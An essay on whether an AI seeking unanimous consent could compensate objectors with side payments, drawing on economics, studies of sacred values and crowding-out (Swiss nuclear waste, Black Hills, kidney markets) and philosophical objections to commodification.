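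The case for handing authority to an AI rests on health and safety, which a rich and capable AI could provide. Moore's objection is about who rules, so better medicine would not answer it. The dispute doesn't show what anyone would accept, because nobody in it was offering or refusing a payment, and executives of rival companies have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. But under a unanimity rule, one person who would not accept an AI government at any price could block it.

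### Wants that grow with wealth

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the people who decide society's direction will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. This would probably change what they spend their money on.

Suppose a woman's well-being is the natural logarithm of what she spends on herself, plus 0.001 for every unit she spends on a cause. Each of her first 1,000 units adds more to her well-being if she spends it on herself, so she gives the cause only what she has beyond that. With 100 units she gives it nothing, but with a million she gives it 99.9 percent of her wealth.

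This would be good news if people's causes were mostly altruistic, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they might not be. One person might want to own galaxies as collector's items, another might want ever more shrines to himself, and a third might want more galaxy-sized works of art than her rival has. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away only about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. They consider this weak evidence that great wealth does not reliably make people generous.

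The woman with a cause is easy to compensate, because each unit she spends on it is worth as much to her as the last. If she has a million units, 10,000 more will make up for a loss of 10 in utility. Someone with the same wealth and purely logarithmic utility would need about 22 billion more.

However, people like her also have good reason to fight over resources. They value every unit equally, so a grab is worth trying with a 56 percent chance of success. Growth also can't go on forever. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could reach between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> stars. That is more than 100 million stars for each person alive, but someone who always wants more would still want other people's stars.

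An AI could probably win wide support for its first improvements, even if some people would need compensation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people with different moral views each ranking the improvements they want. Ending extreme poverty and easily curable diseases might come near the top of every list. The lists would have less in common further down, and eventually one view's ideal future would rule out another's.

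How soon this happens depends partly on whether people disagree only about how to use scarce resources. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares a lot about cheap meat and only a little about animals. She allows factory farming in a poor society but discourages it in a sufficiently rich one, because acting on even her slight concern for animals is then worth the cost. Meat eaters with a veto might agree if they could have engineered meat that tasted the same. But if one person wants a practice to continue somewhere and another wants it to exist nowhere, more wealth does not bring them closer to agreement.

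### Whose money would the AI be spending?

In project Z, an outsider paid Cem 7 to accept a loss of 6. An AI could do the same only if it owned the money it paid out. If a company's shareholders own that money, every payment is a loss to them, and a unanimity rule would let them refuse.

The people receiving the money may also have a claim to it already. Suppose Cem is entitled to 10 units of the AI's wealth, and the AI offers him 7 to accept project X, which would leave him 6 worse off. If he receives the 7 on top of the 10, he gains 1 from the deal. But if the AI ignores his claim and he would get nothing by refusing, he will accept the 7 and end up 1 ahead, when he should have had 10 without accepting the project. His consent shows only that he prefers the deal to getting nothing, and whether the AI has compensated him depends on what he was owed.

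People have proposed several grounds for such a claim. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, the American senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have created, so the public should share in the wealth it produces. This supports a claim to some share, but it does not establish how large a share, since the companies also contributed money and work. It also does not explain why only Americans should benefit, as they would under his bill, when the knowledge came from all of humanity.

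Bostrom and colleagues argue that if superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if all goes well. The share should compensate her for bearing the risk, because nobody can compensate her after a catastrophe has killed her.

The price of such a risk again depends on how rich a person already is. Suppose the chance of death is 10 percent, death has a utility of 0, and survivors with wealth *w* have a utility of *w*/(1 + *w*). Someone with a wealth of 1 would accept the risk if surviving meant having at least 1.25. Someone with a wealth of 9 already has a utility of 0.9 and would refuse any finite sum, because utility stays below 1 at any finite wealth and a 90 percent chance of it is therefore worth less than 0.9.

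If the girl is owed money for the risk, the AI cannot also count that money as payment for her consent to something else. Giving her a share of the benefits afterwards is not the same as getting her consent beforehand, since nobody asked her whether to take the risk.

If an AI decided both what people are owed and what they are offered, the two would be even harder to separate. Mills reports that Amodei described one such possible economy in a 2024 essay. In that economy, superintelligent systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Cem could then not know what he would have received if he had refused project X, unless the AI told him and he believed it.

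### Proposals for sharing the income

Bostrom and colleagues would give a share to everyone alive when superintelligence arrives. They calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of its output could pay every person $40,000 a year. That growth would require about six doublings, which would take some two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that, once machines reach human level, the economy could double every year or even every month.

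They also argue that at such levels of wealth, whether a rich state gives anything away matters more than whether it gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent of its income. Giving everyone a small share is a sensible way to prevent poverty, but it would not necessarily win everyone's consent. With logarithmic utility, an extra $40,000 a year is worth 3.7 units to someone who lives on $1,000, 0.7 to someone who lives on $40,000, and only 0.04 to someone who lives on $1 million. If AI replaced almost all human labour, a worker who lost a $100,000 salary and received $40,000 instead would be 0.9 units worse off, before counting anything else she valued about her job.

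Current proposals are much smaller and mostly national. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would use a one-time tax to move half of the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying everyone in America a little over $1,000 a year. Divided among everyone in the world, those yearly payments would come to about $43 each. For an American who lives on $50,000 a year, $1,000 makes up for a loss of only 0.02 units.

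The bill would give the public some control as well as money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions by the companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* highlights the commission's power. The bill would not give individual citizens a veto. Under a unanimity rule, the shareholders who would lose half their stock would veto it.

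OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI calls this and the paper's other ideas exploratory. The Decoder notes that the proposals deal mostly with the United States, although OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

OpenAI has reportedly offered to start the fund with 1 to 5 percent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, valued the company at $850 billion in June. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake that paid out 5 percent of its value each year would give each American about $6 a year.

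OpenAI would donate these shares voluntarily, so its offer fits a unanimity rule better than a tax does, provided its shareholders agree. But the company may want something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. The shares would then be a side payment to the government, and the people regulation would have protected might lose more than $6 a year.

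In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) connects such payments with the growing opposition to data centres. He calls for a national fund that would help build AI and share the wealth from it. He recalls the first steam-powered mill in London, which burned down in the eighteenth century. Many people suspected local millers who feared it would ruin their trade. The millers had no veto over the mill, but people who expect to lose from a project and receive nothing may find other ways to stop it.

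An unconditional income would also change later negotiations. If Cem receives $40,000 a year whether or not he accepts project X, the money becomes part of his status quo, and the AI has to offer him something more for his consent. His consent then costs more, but it is also better evidence that the project is good for him.

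## Offers of money that people refuse

If Cem turns down 7 for his consent, a rich AI can offer him 70 or 7,000. Raising the offer works only if there is some sum he would accept. People sometimes refuse to give something up at any price, and a larger offer can make them angrier than a smaller one.

### Preferences without a price

Suppose project X would flood the graves of Cem's parents. Cem prefers whichever outcome leaves more of his family's graves intact, and he considers money only if there is no difference. He would therefore choose one coin and the graves over a billion coins without them. Economists call this a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Cem has no reservation price for X, so no side payment can bring X into the agreed set.

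If one person in a million has a strict priority that rules out a measure, about 8,000 people worldwide will veto it.

A package may still work if it offers Cem more of what he values most. If a planned road would destroy four other family graves, he could accept the flooding of his parents' two graves in return for moving the road.

A strict priority can lead to the same refusals as a very large loss. Suppose Cem's utility from a wealth of *w* is again *w*/(1 + *w*), which stays below 1, and losing the graves subtracts 2, so he refuses every sum. The two lead to different choices when the loss is only a risk. If X had a 10 percent chance of flooding the graves, his expected loss would be 0.2 units of utility. With a wealth of 1, he would accept that risk for another 1.33 units of wealth, which would raise his utility from wealth from 0.5 to 0.7. If he instead gave the graves strict priority,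 he would refuse any payment to accept even a one-in-a-billion risk, and he would spend everything he owned on a wall that removed it.

Hardly anyone behaves like that. Parents who would never sell a child's life still drive the child to a restaurant, accepting a tiny risk of the child's death for a pleasant evening. Many refusals on principle are probably rules against certain exchanges instead. A villager might accept a waste dump as a duty but refuse to be paid for it. The dump would then be in the agreed set only if no payment came with it, whereas in all the earlier calculations extra money never made an option worse.

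### Taboo trade-offs

A sacred value is one that a person says must not be traded for material benefit, however large. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time. Tetlock calls a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

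People often disagree about which things are sacred. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives the example of abortion, where one side treats a woman's right to choose as sacred and the other a fetus's right to life.

People can become more willing to trade such values when the exchange is described differently. Scientific American reports that people are more willing to sell their organs when told that this is the only way to prevent deaths. Findings like this have led to the claim that many sacred values are "pseudosacred", and that people will compromise on them once the stakes are high enough.

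The organ example supports only part of that claim. People who change their minds do so after learning that lives depend on the sale, so they are weighing one sacred value against another. This shows that their objection to selling organs was not absolute, but not that more money alone would have overcome it. An AI could point out that a deal serves another sacred value if that was true, but if it made this up, people's consent would be based on a false belief.

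### Three versions of a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) questioned people who had a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most early experiments on taboo trade-offs had asked American students about unrealistic cases.

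All the participants in the study opposed the compromises. Absolutists, who rejected any such trade no matter how much their people would gain, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

Each group took part in two experiments. In each experiment, a third of the participants considered a compromise in exchange for peace, a third considered the same deal with an added benefit, and a third considered it with a symbolic concession by the other side.

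| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
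| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, without admitting any | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the land |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
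| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate, in a symbolic way |

Adding a benefit to a compromise reduced anger and support for violence among opponents who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased both among those who did.

The symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. This happened even though participants did not think the concessions made the deal more likely to succeed.

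This resembles the package of X and Y in one respect, since a deal in which each side gave up something sacred reduced hostility on both sides. Settlers were less hostile when Palestinians gave up the right of return, which most of the refugees held sacred. Refugees were less hostile when Israel gave up its sacred right to the West Bank, which many settlers would never do for money. But Ginges and colleagues measured hostility, not acceptance, and under a unanimity rule a person who is less angry about a deal can still veto it.

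The deals were also hypothetical, and some of the payments were smaller than they sound. Israel had about seven million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 per person. A settler who would lose his home might well find that amount insulting. But the small payments cannot explain the whole result, because the promise of peace and prosperity also made absolutist settlers more hostile.

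The statistical tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the direction the researchers had predicted. A more cautious two-tailed test would roughly double the p-values. The finding that added benefits backfire would still hold, since the p-values for support for violence would rise only from at most 0.0065 to at most 0.013. The finding that a symbolic concession reduced settlers' average support for violence is weaker, because its p-value would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.12.

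Later surveys found similar reactions, with some exceptions. In a survey of 1,997 Iranians, a small minority treated nuclear energy as sacred, and both rewards and sanctions made them angrier about giving it up. The survey found no such effect for nuclear weapons.

Ginges and Atran (2009), in *What Motivates Participation in Violent Political Action*, asked 1,266 Palestinian Muslims whether it would be acceptable for a suicide bomber's family to request compensation. More than 90 percent said no, and they objected more strongly to a request for a million Jordanian dinars than to one for 10,000. Ginges and Atran warn that such answers may be posturing. People also disapprove of greed, so a larger request could seem worse even to someone who saw nothing sacred at stake.

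### Nuclear waste in a Swiss village

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in and around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site there. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8 percent of the 305 residents said yes. When the same people heard that everyone would receive a yearly payment, only 24.6 percent said yes. In a second survey of 206 people, support fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent.

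The size of the payment, which went up to about $8,700 a person, made no difference. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee raised their offer to those who had refused it, only one person changed their mind. At least 80 of the 305 residents had been willing to take the waste without payment but refused it when they were offered money.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment crowds out civic duty. In their view, the villagers had accepted that the waste had to go somewhere, and the offer turned a contribution to the country into a sale. People may instead have taken an offer of thousands of dollars as a sign of danger, but Frey and Oberholzer-Gee looked for this and found little evidence of it. Some residents may also have refused in the hope of a better offer, although few accepted one when it was made. And because the same people answered both questions, they may have taken the second as an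 invitation to reconsider.

Better information could persuade people who refuse because they have overestimated the danger, and a larger offer could persuade those who are holding out for more money, but neither would persuade someone who objects to being paid.

The village's later vote was quite different from the survey. According to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the organisation responsible for disposing of the waste, 63 percent of voters in Wolfenschiessen agreed to host the company that would build and run the store. The wider canton of Nidwalden then blocked the project in 1995, with 52.5 percent against, and rejected a plan for a test tunnel in 2002, with 57.5 percent against. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the village, which would have gained financially, was again in favour.

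The vote on the company and the survey put different questions to people, and money for a village may feel less like a bribe than money for each resident. Still, the prospect of payment evidently did not turn most of the villagers against the project. Opposition from the rest of the canton stopped it. Later changes to Swiss law removed the canton's veto, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*, which also reports a further vote in which nearly 80 percent opposed the store.

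The Swiss Federal Office of Energy now uses one word for compensation for proven harm and another for money that a region receives solely because it is helping with a national task. This lets people accept the money without seeing it as the price of their safety. In a survey described in gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 percent of Swiss citizens supported a reward for the host region, provided it was not excessive.

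### Later tests of paying the neighbours

In *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, Simora (2017) randomly divided more than 6,500 Germans into groups to avoid asking the same people twice. All of them imagined a referendum on new power lines near their homes. Some heard that their community would receive a yearly sum per household for nature conservation, and others heard that their own household would receive the money.

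| Yearly payment per household | In favour if paid to the community | In favour if paid to the household |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Household payments of €100 and €250 reduced support by about five percentage points, far less than in the Swiss survey. None of the other payments had a statistically significant effect. Simora suggests that a large enough sum might raise support, though at a questionable cost. The figures are consistent with this but do not show it, because the difference in effect between €250 and €500 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also does not show whether people felt bribed or suspected that the power lines were harmful.

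Results for nuclear waste differ too. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports that offers of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition. People's views depended heavily on how dangerous they thought the waste would be to future generations, and partly on whether they trusted the government to manage it. But in a randomised experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024, *Nuclear waste in my backyard*) found that a local referendum combined with payments could overcome opposition to a waste store.

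The same money can also win support for one project and not for another. In *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*, Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) showed 578 people in Boston pictures of new buildings added to their own neighbourhoods. Compensation from the developer increased support for market-rate housing but not for affordable housing. Cash worked no better or worse than spending on public amenities. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner suggest that affordable housing makes people think about their attitudes to the poor, so their own finances matter less.

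Together, these experiments make it unlikely that payment generally backfires. But an AI could not assume that payment always helps, and it would have to find out both the size of an offer and how people understood it.

### The Black Hills

The Sioux have refused compensation for the Black Hills of South Dakota for more than four decades. An 1868 treaty had reserved the hills for them and required three quarters of their adult men to approve any later sale. After the discovery of gold, Congress cut off the tribes' food rations to make them give up the land. It took the land in 1877 with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, or about $105 million with interest.

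The tribes left the money in a government account, where it had grown to about $1.3 billion by 2011. More recent estimates put it at around $2 billion. Many Sioux consider the hills sacred and say they are not for sale. Some Sioux reservations are among the poorest places in the United States, so refusing the money is costly and therefore better evidence of principle than a survey answer.

They also have practical reasons to refuse. Accepting the money could end their claim to the land. The award may also be too low, since a court based it on the land's value in 1877 and not on what the tribes would accept. Divided among well over 100,000 people, $2 billion is less than $20,000 each. A single mine in the hills, the Homestake, produced about 40 million ounces of gold. At $3,000 an ounce, that gold would be worth $120 billion before mining costs.

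An offer of land had more appeal. In 1985 Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the Black Hills to the Sioux, excluding Mount Rushmore and private property. Many Sioux leaders supported his bill, but it failed after South Dakota's politicians opposed it.

Some Sioux disagree with the refusal, and in 2009 some tribal members sued unsuccessfully to have the money paid out. The tribes hold the claim collectively, so a member who would accept the money cannot sell a share of the hills. If an AI sought each individual's consent instead, it would get some acceptances, but it would bypass the body that the Sioux regard as entitled to decide.

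### Farmers and data centres

Developers seeking sites for AI data centres have recently met similar refusals. Roepel (2026), in *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*, describes farmers who turn down life-changing sums to preserve their legacies. Tom's Hardware's *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland* quotes a landowner as saying, "they call us old stupid farmers, you know, but we're not".

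These refusals are probably less common than such stories suggest, because a farmer who sells for a good price rarely makes the news. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes a landowner who wants to sell and who argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will move to willing neighbours. Such a developer doesn't need any one family's consent, just as the delivery truck could take another street.

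The neighbours of a willing seller may still object. The same article mentions a wave of moratoriums across 500 jurisdictions and public opposition of 70 percent. A town that bans data centres might still accept them for enough money. Its residents may expect noise and higher electricity bills while the landowner gets the money, in which case they object to a loss for which nobody has offered to compensate them.

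### Telling a principle from a high price

No number of refusals can prove that a person has no price, although a single acceptance proves that they do have one. The Kentucky family's refusal shows only that their price, if it exists, is above $26 million.

Asking people whether they would refuse any amount of money is not very reliable, because they lose nothing by saying yes. In one survey, 334 Americans chose between pairs of opposing statements and then said whether any amount of money would make them switch. On average they refused for 22 of the 31 pairs they saw, although the full list included trivial choices such as being a Mac or a PC person. Gregory Berns and colleagues ran a similar test in 2012 in which people could sell their positions for real money. Those who had said they would not switch for any sum were much less likely to sell, so the answers have some predictive value.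 But the payments were at most $100 per statement, so the test gives little evidence of what the same people would do for a million.

We can learn more about why someone refuses an offer by changing something other than the sum. Suppose a farmer refuses $16 million from a data centre developer but would sell the land for $2 million to someone who promised to farm it. He is willing to take money for the land as long as it remains a farm. If an apology or the return of some land changes a person's answer when a much larger sum does not, the person is probably not objecting to the price.

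Asking about small risks can also show whether people give the graves strict priority. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance that a project floods the graves, in return for a new road, does not, though that person may still refuse any sum for their certain destruction. People who refuse an offer in public but would accept it in private may be protecting their reputation.

Anger is less reliable, because a skilled bargainer can fake it. An AI that made generous concessions to everyone who claimed a sacred value would invite false claims. It could instead take each refusal at face value and drop the project. People who were holding out for a higher price would then have a reason to come back and name one. Those who had refused on principle would not face a series of ever larger offers, which the experiments with settlers and students suggest could make them more hostile.

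## The objection that some values should not be priced

An AI could leave alone the people who refuse every offer. But many people would, for enough money, sell things they believe they ought not to sell, and some philosophers think nobody should make them the offer. They object to commodification, which means treating something as an item to buy and sell.

Suppose project X is a farm that will keep hens in cages. Ann would earn 10 from it. Cem would lose nothing himself, but he believes caging hens is wrong, so he intends to veto it. Ann offers him 7. He accepts, though he still believes the farm is wrong. Because Cem prefers the farm with the payment to the status quo, the deal is in the agreed set.

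### Four objections to paying Cem

Elizabeth Anderson objects to the attitude that such a payment expresses. She holds that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child, and putting a price on something treats it like the tool. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), she argues that anyone who cares about freedom should therefore accept stricter limits on markets, because people need room to value things in these other ways. Cem was objecting to how people treat hens, but Ann responded as if he had asked for payment.

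Michael Sandel (2013) worries more about what money does to the thing sold. He points out that a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, but a hired friend is not a friend. In other cases money changes the norms around a practice. When some childcare centres in Israel began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, because they now saw lateness as a service they were paying for. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who ran the study, found that the lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine. If Ann regularly paid people who objected to her farms, her neighbours might start to hear every moral objection as a request for money, even from people who wanted none.

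Payment does not always have this effect. Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due* cites a large field experiment in Switzerland in which offering lottery tickets brought more people to blood drives. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, the philosopher Debra Satz agrees with Sandel that markets shape a culture. But she thinks worries about corruption give little guidance on where to allow markets, except for a few goods, such as friendship, that a sale destroys.

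Satz's own objection concerns inequality, as does part of Michael Walzer's. Satz worries about markets in which desperate people sell to rich ones, and about markets that stop citizens from dealing with each other as equals. Walzer holds that love, honour and public office each have their own rules, and that people should not be able to buy them. He gives bribery and simony (the sale of church offices) as examples, which Jason Brennan quotes in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015).

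This applies to the sale of consent. Suppose two people object to the farm equally strongly, but one is a thousand times richer. With logarithmic utility, the poorer one would settle for a thousandth as much money. An AI could pay both the larger sum, or make them equally rich before asking. That might satisfy Satz, but it would not satisfy Anderson or Sandel, because they object to the sale of certain things even between equals.

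The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin objects to pricing things that are closely tied to a particular person's identity. Insurance money compensates a jeweller for a stolen wedding ring, but the same sum does not compensate someone who has worn the ring for thirty years. Cem's conviction may be like the worn ring if he has campaigned for hens all his life, and like the jeweller's ring if he formed his opinion last week. Radin often prefers regulating such sales to banning them, because a ban can hurt poor people who have little else to sell.

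### A million dollars to end a friendship

In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), Chang imagines a billionaire who offers her a million dollars to stop being friends with Eve. Joseph Raz had argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a friend would refuse and resent such an offer, and that people who lack this response cannot be friends with anyone.

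Raz then asked what a friend must believe to respond like this. She can't think that friendship is worse than money or equal to it. But if she thought it was better, she should be glad to buy friends as well. Raz concluded that a friend must regard friendship and money as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He called such values incommensurable, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that philosophers use the word in several ways.

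Incomparability differs from the strict priority that Cem gave to his parents' graves. Cem could still rank any two outcomes, but Raz's friend has no ranking between keeping Eve and taking the million. Her loss therefore has no size that a payment could offset, and even if she took the million, that would not show that the money had made up for losing Eve.

Chang replies that someone who thinks Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar has compared the two and is no worse a friend for it. Chang also argues that people's friendships cannot depend on which side they take in a philosophical debate about comparing values. This convincingly answers Raz's claim about what friends must believe. It does not challenge his point about behaviour, and Chang accepts that anyone willing to trade a friend for a dollar does not know what friendship is.

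Raz also noticed that people who would never take money to stop seeing a friend will move away for a better-paid job. Chang adds that many workers accept higher wages for exposure to substances that cause cancer, although most people would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. A job is part of a whole way of life, in which friendship competes with other things. So a package may win consent where a side payment of the same value would offend. Cem might accept the farm as part of a plan to feed the region, even if he would resent an offer of 7 for his signature.

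### Does payment change what people think?

Cem's signature shows that he prefers the farm and 7 units to having neither, but not that he and Ann agree about hens. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act where people's improved wishes agree, and an AI that paid for signatures could collect billions of them without finding any such agreement. The AI could check by asking whether Cem would still sign without the money. If he wouldn't, the payment got his signature without changing his view.

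Payment can also change people's opinions. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was fun. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who received $20, perhaps because $20 was enough to excuse the lie. An AI that pays generously might therefore change people's behaviour more than their beliefs. And if Cem talked himself into approving of the farm after taking the money, his new opinion would not be evidence that the hens were content.

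Sometimes a person can take the money without going against his own values. If Cem judges acts by their results, he could give the 7 to a charity that frees more hens than the farm will cage. The deal would then be a moral trade, like the one between Victoria and Paul. If he thinks caging hens is wrong whatever the results, he can't justify signing on those grounds.

### An experiment on paying kidney donors

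Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys*, tested whether people's moral objections to a market depend on how much good it does. In late 2017 they asked 2,666 American adults about paying kidney donors, which American law forbids. They randomly assigned each person one of eight systems, which differed in the form of payment (cash or benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers), its value ($30,000 or $100,000) and who paid (the patient or a public agency).

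Each person then chose five times between this system and the current one. In the first choice, the new system would produce about 19,000 transplants a year, roughly the existing number. By the fifth, it would produce 38,000, roughly enough to meet yearly demand.

| Response as the number of transplants rose | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Always in favour of payment | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
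| Changed from opposed to in favour | 18% |
| Changed from in favour to opposed | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

About 18 percent came to accept payment once it would provide enough extra transplants. Almost 40 percent of this group switched at the first increase, while 15 percent switched only when the system met all of the demand.

Before each choice, about half of the participants rated their system on six moral questions, such as whether it exploited donors or violated human dignity. Among people who switched to supporting payment, moral concerns fell as the number of transplants rose. They seem to have changed their judgement as well as their answer. This is reasonable, because the number of lives saved is relevant to whether a payment is wrong, whereas Cem's 7 is not relevant to whether caging hens is wrong.

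Elias and colleagues also offered most participants an extra dollar if they let the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that wants to allow more kinds of payment to donors. Of those who had opposed payment all five times, 21.4 percent agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of the others. Some firm opponents thus accepted money to support something they had just rejected, although with only a dollar at stake they may not all have thought about it much. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because more than half of the other participants turned down the dollar too.

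Support was about 15 percentage points lower if the patient paid than if a public agency did, mostly because people thought this would be unfair to patients. Neither the size of the payment nor whether it was in cash or vouchers significantly affected support, although cash raised more moral concerns. This pattern fits Satz's worry about wealth better than a general dislike of money. But even if a public agency paid and everyone who needed a kidney got one, 23 percent still preferred the current system, and under a unanimity rule any one of them could block the change.

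### Selling votes and trading them

Almost everyone condemns the sale of votes, yet legislators trade votes openly and candidates win votes by promising tax cuts. Sandel (1998), in *What Money Can't Buy*, asks how a $500 tax cut differs from a $500 bribe. The tax cut comes from public funds, but Sandel thinks that makes it worse. The candidate may break the promise, but a 50 percent chance of $500 is still worth $250. Campaign promises are made in public, but an open market in votes would be public too. Sandel concludes that if democracy were only a way of adding up people's interests, there would be no good reason to ban the sale of votes. He thinks citizens should instead deliberate about the common good, and he objects to both the bribe and the appeal to self-interest.

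Another, more practical reason to ban vote selling is that it can leave other voters with uncompensated losses. Suppose a project would earn a company 600 and cost each of 101 residents 10. Under majority rule, the company can buy 51 votes at 11 each, for a total of 561. The company gains 39 and each seller gains 1, but the other 50 residents lose 10 each, so the company and residents lose 410 overall. Under a unanimity rule, the company would have to pay all 101 residents at least 10 each, or 1,010 in total, which is more than the project would earn. Selling a veto is therefore less harmful than selling a vote, because everyone else with a veto can still refuse an uncompensated loss.

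Logrolling can harm outsiders too, as it did in the township with 20 roads. But each legislator has one vote on each bill, however rich she is, so trading votes does not give wealthy members more power. Legislators who trade votes are also exchanging one public decision for another. If a legislator sold her vote for a holiday home, people would call it a bribe even if all her colleagues were equally rich, because she holds the vote on behalf of the people she represents.

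The same distinction applies to Cem's veto. If the farm would be noisy, he may sell his consent to the noise, because he would have to hear it. When he objects for the sake of the hens, he acts more like their guardian, and a guardian should not take money for himself to stop protecting them. A unanimity rule can't prevent him from taking it, since the hens have no veto.

### Can people change what a payment means?

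Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply to critics like Anderson and Sandel that the meaning of money is a convention. Brennan gives examples in *The Meaning of Money* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015). Many Westerners find cash an impersonal present, but the Merina people of Madagascar do not, and Americans between the 1870s and 1930s thought it especially thoughtful. Hiring strangers to mourn at a funeral would offend most Americans, but in some cultures dutiful children do it.

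Brennan and Jaworski argue that people should judge such conventions by the harm they cause. People once thought life insurance expressed a wish to profit from death, and those who went without it for that reason left their orphans dependent on charity. Brennan and Jaworski say people should change their idea of respect if a market in kidneys would save many lives and the only objection is that selling organs seems disrespectful. They limit this argument to cases where there is no other serious objection, such as exploitation or the violation of someone's rights.

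Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, accepts that the symbolic meaning of a sale is conventional but says that many critics have a different objection, that some sales involve a morally wrong attitude to the thing sold, whatever message the sale sends. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* adds that the message itself can cause or be part of a further wrong.

The hen farm example supports Layman. If everyone came to see payments to objectors as a sign of respect, Cem would no longer feel insulted by Ann's offer, but the hens would still be in cages. In other cases the insult may be the whole problem, and then Brennan and Jaworski are right that a different custom would solve it. But an AI that needs everyone's consent has to work with the customs people have now. If it first persuaded them to feel differently about money, it would be changing the preferences it was supposed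 to respect.

### Payments that answer the objection

None of the four objections rules out every payment. Satz's allows payments between people who are equal enough, and Radin's allows people to sell things that are not closely tied to their identity. Sandel says critics must show how money corrupts each particular good. Anderson objects to market payment for things people should value in other ways, so her objection may not apply to other kinds of exchange.

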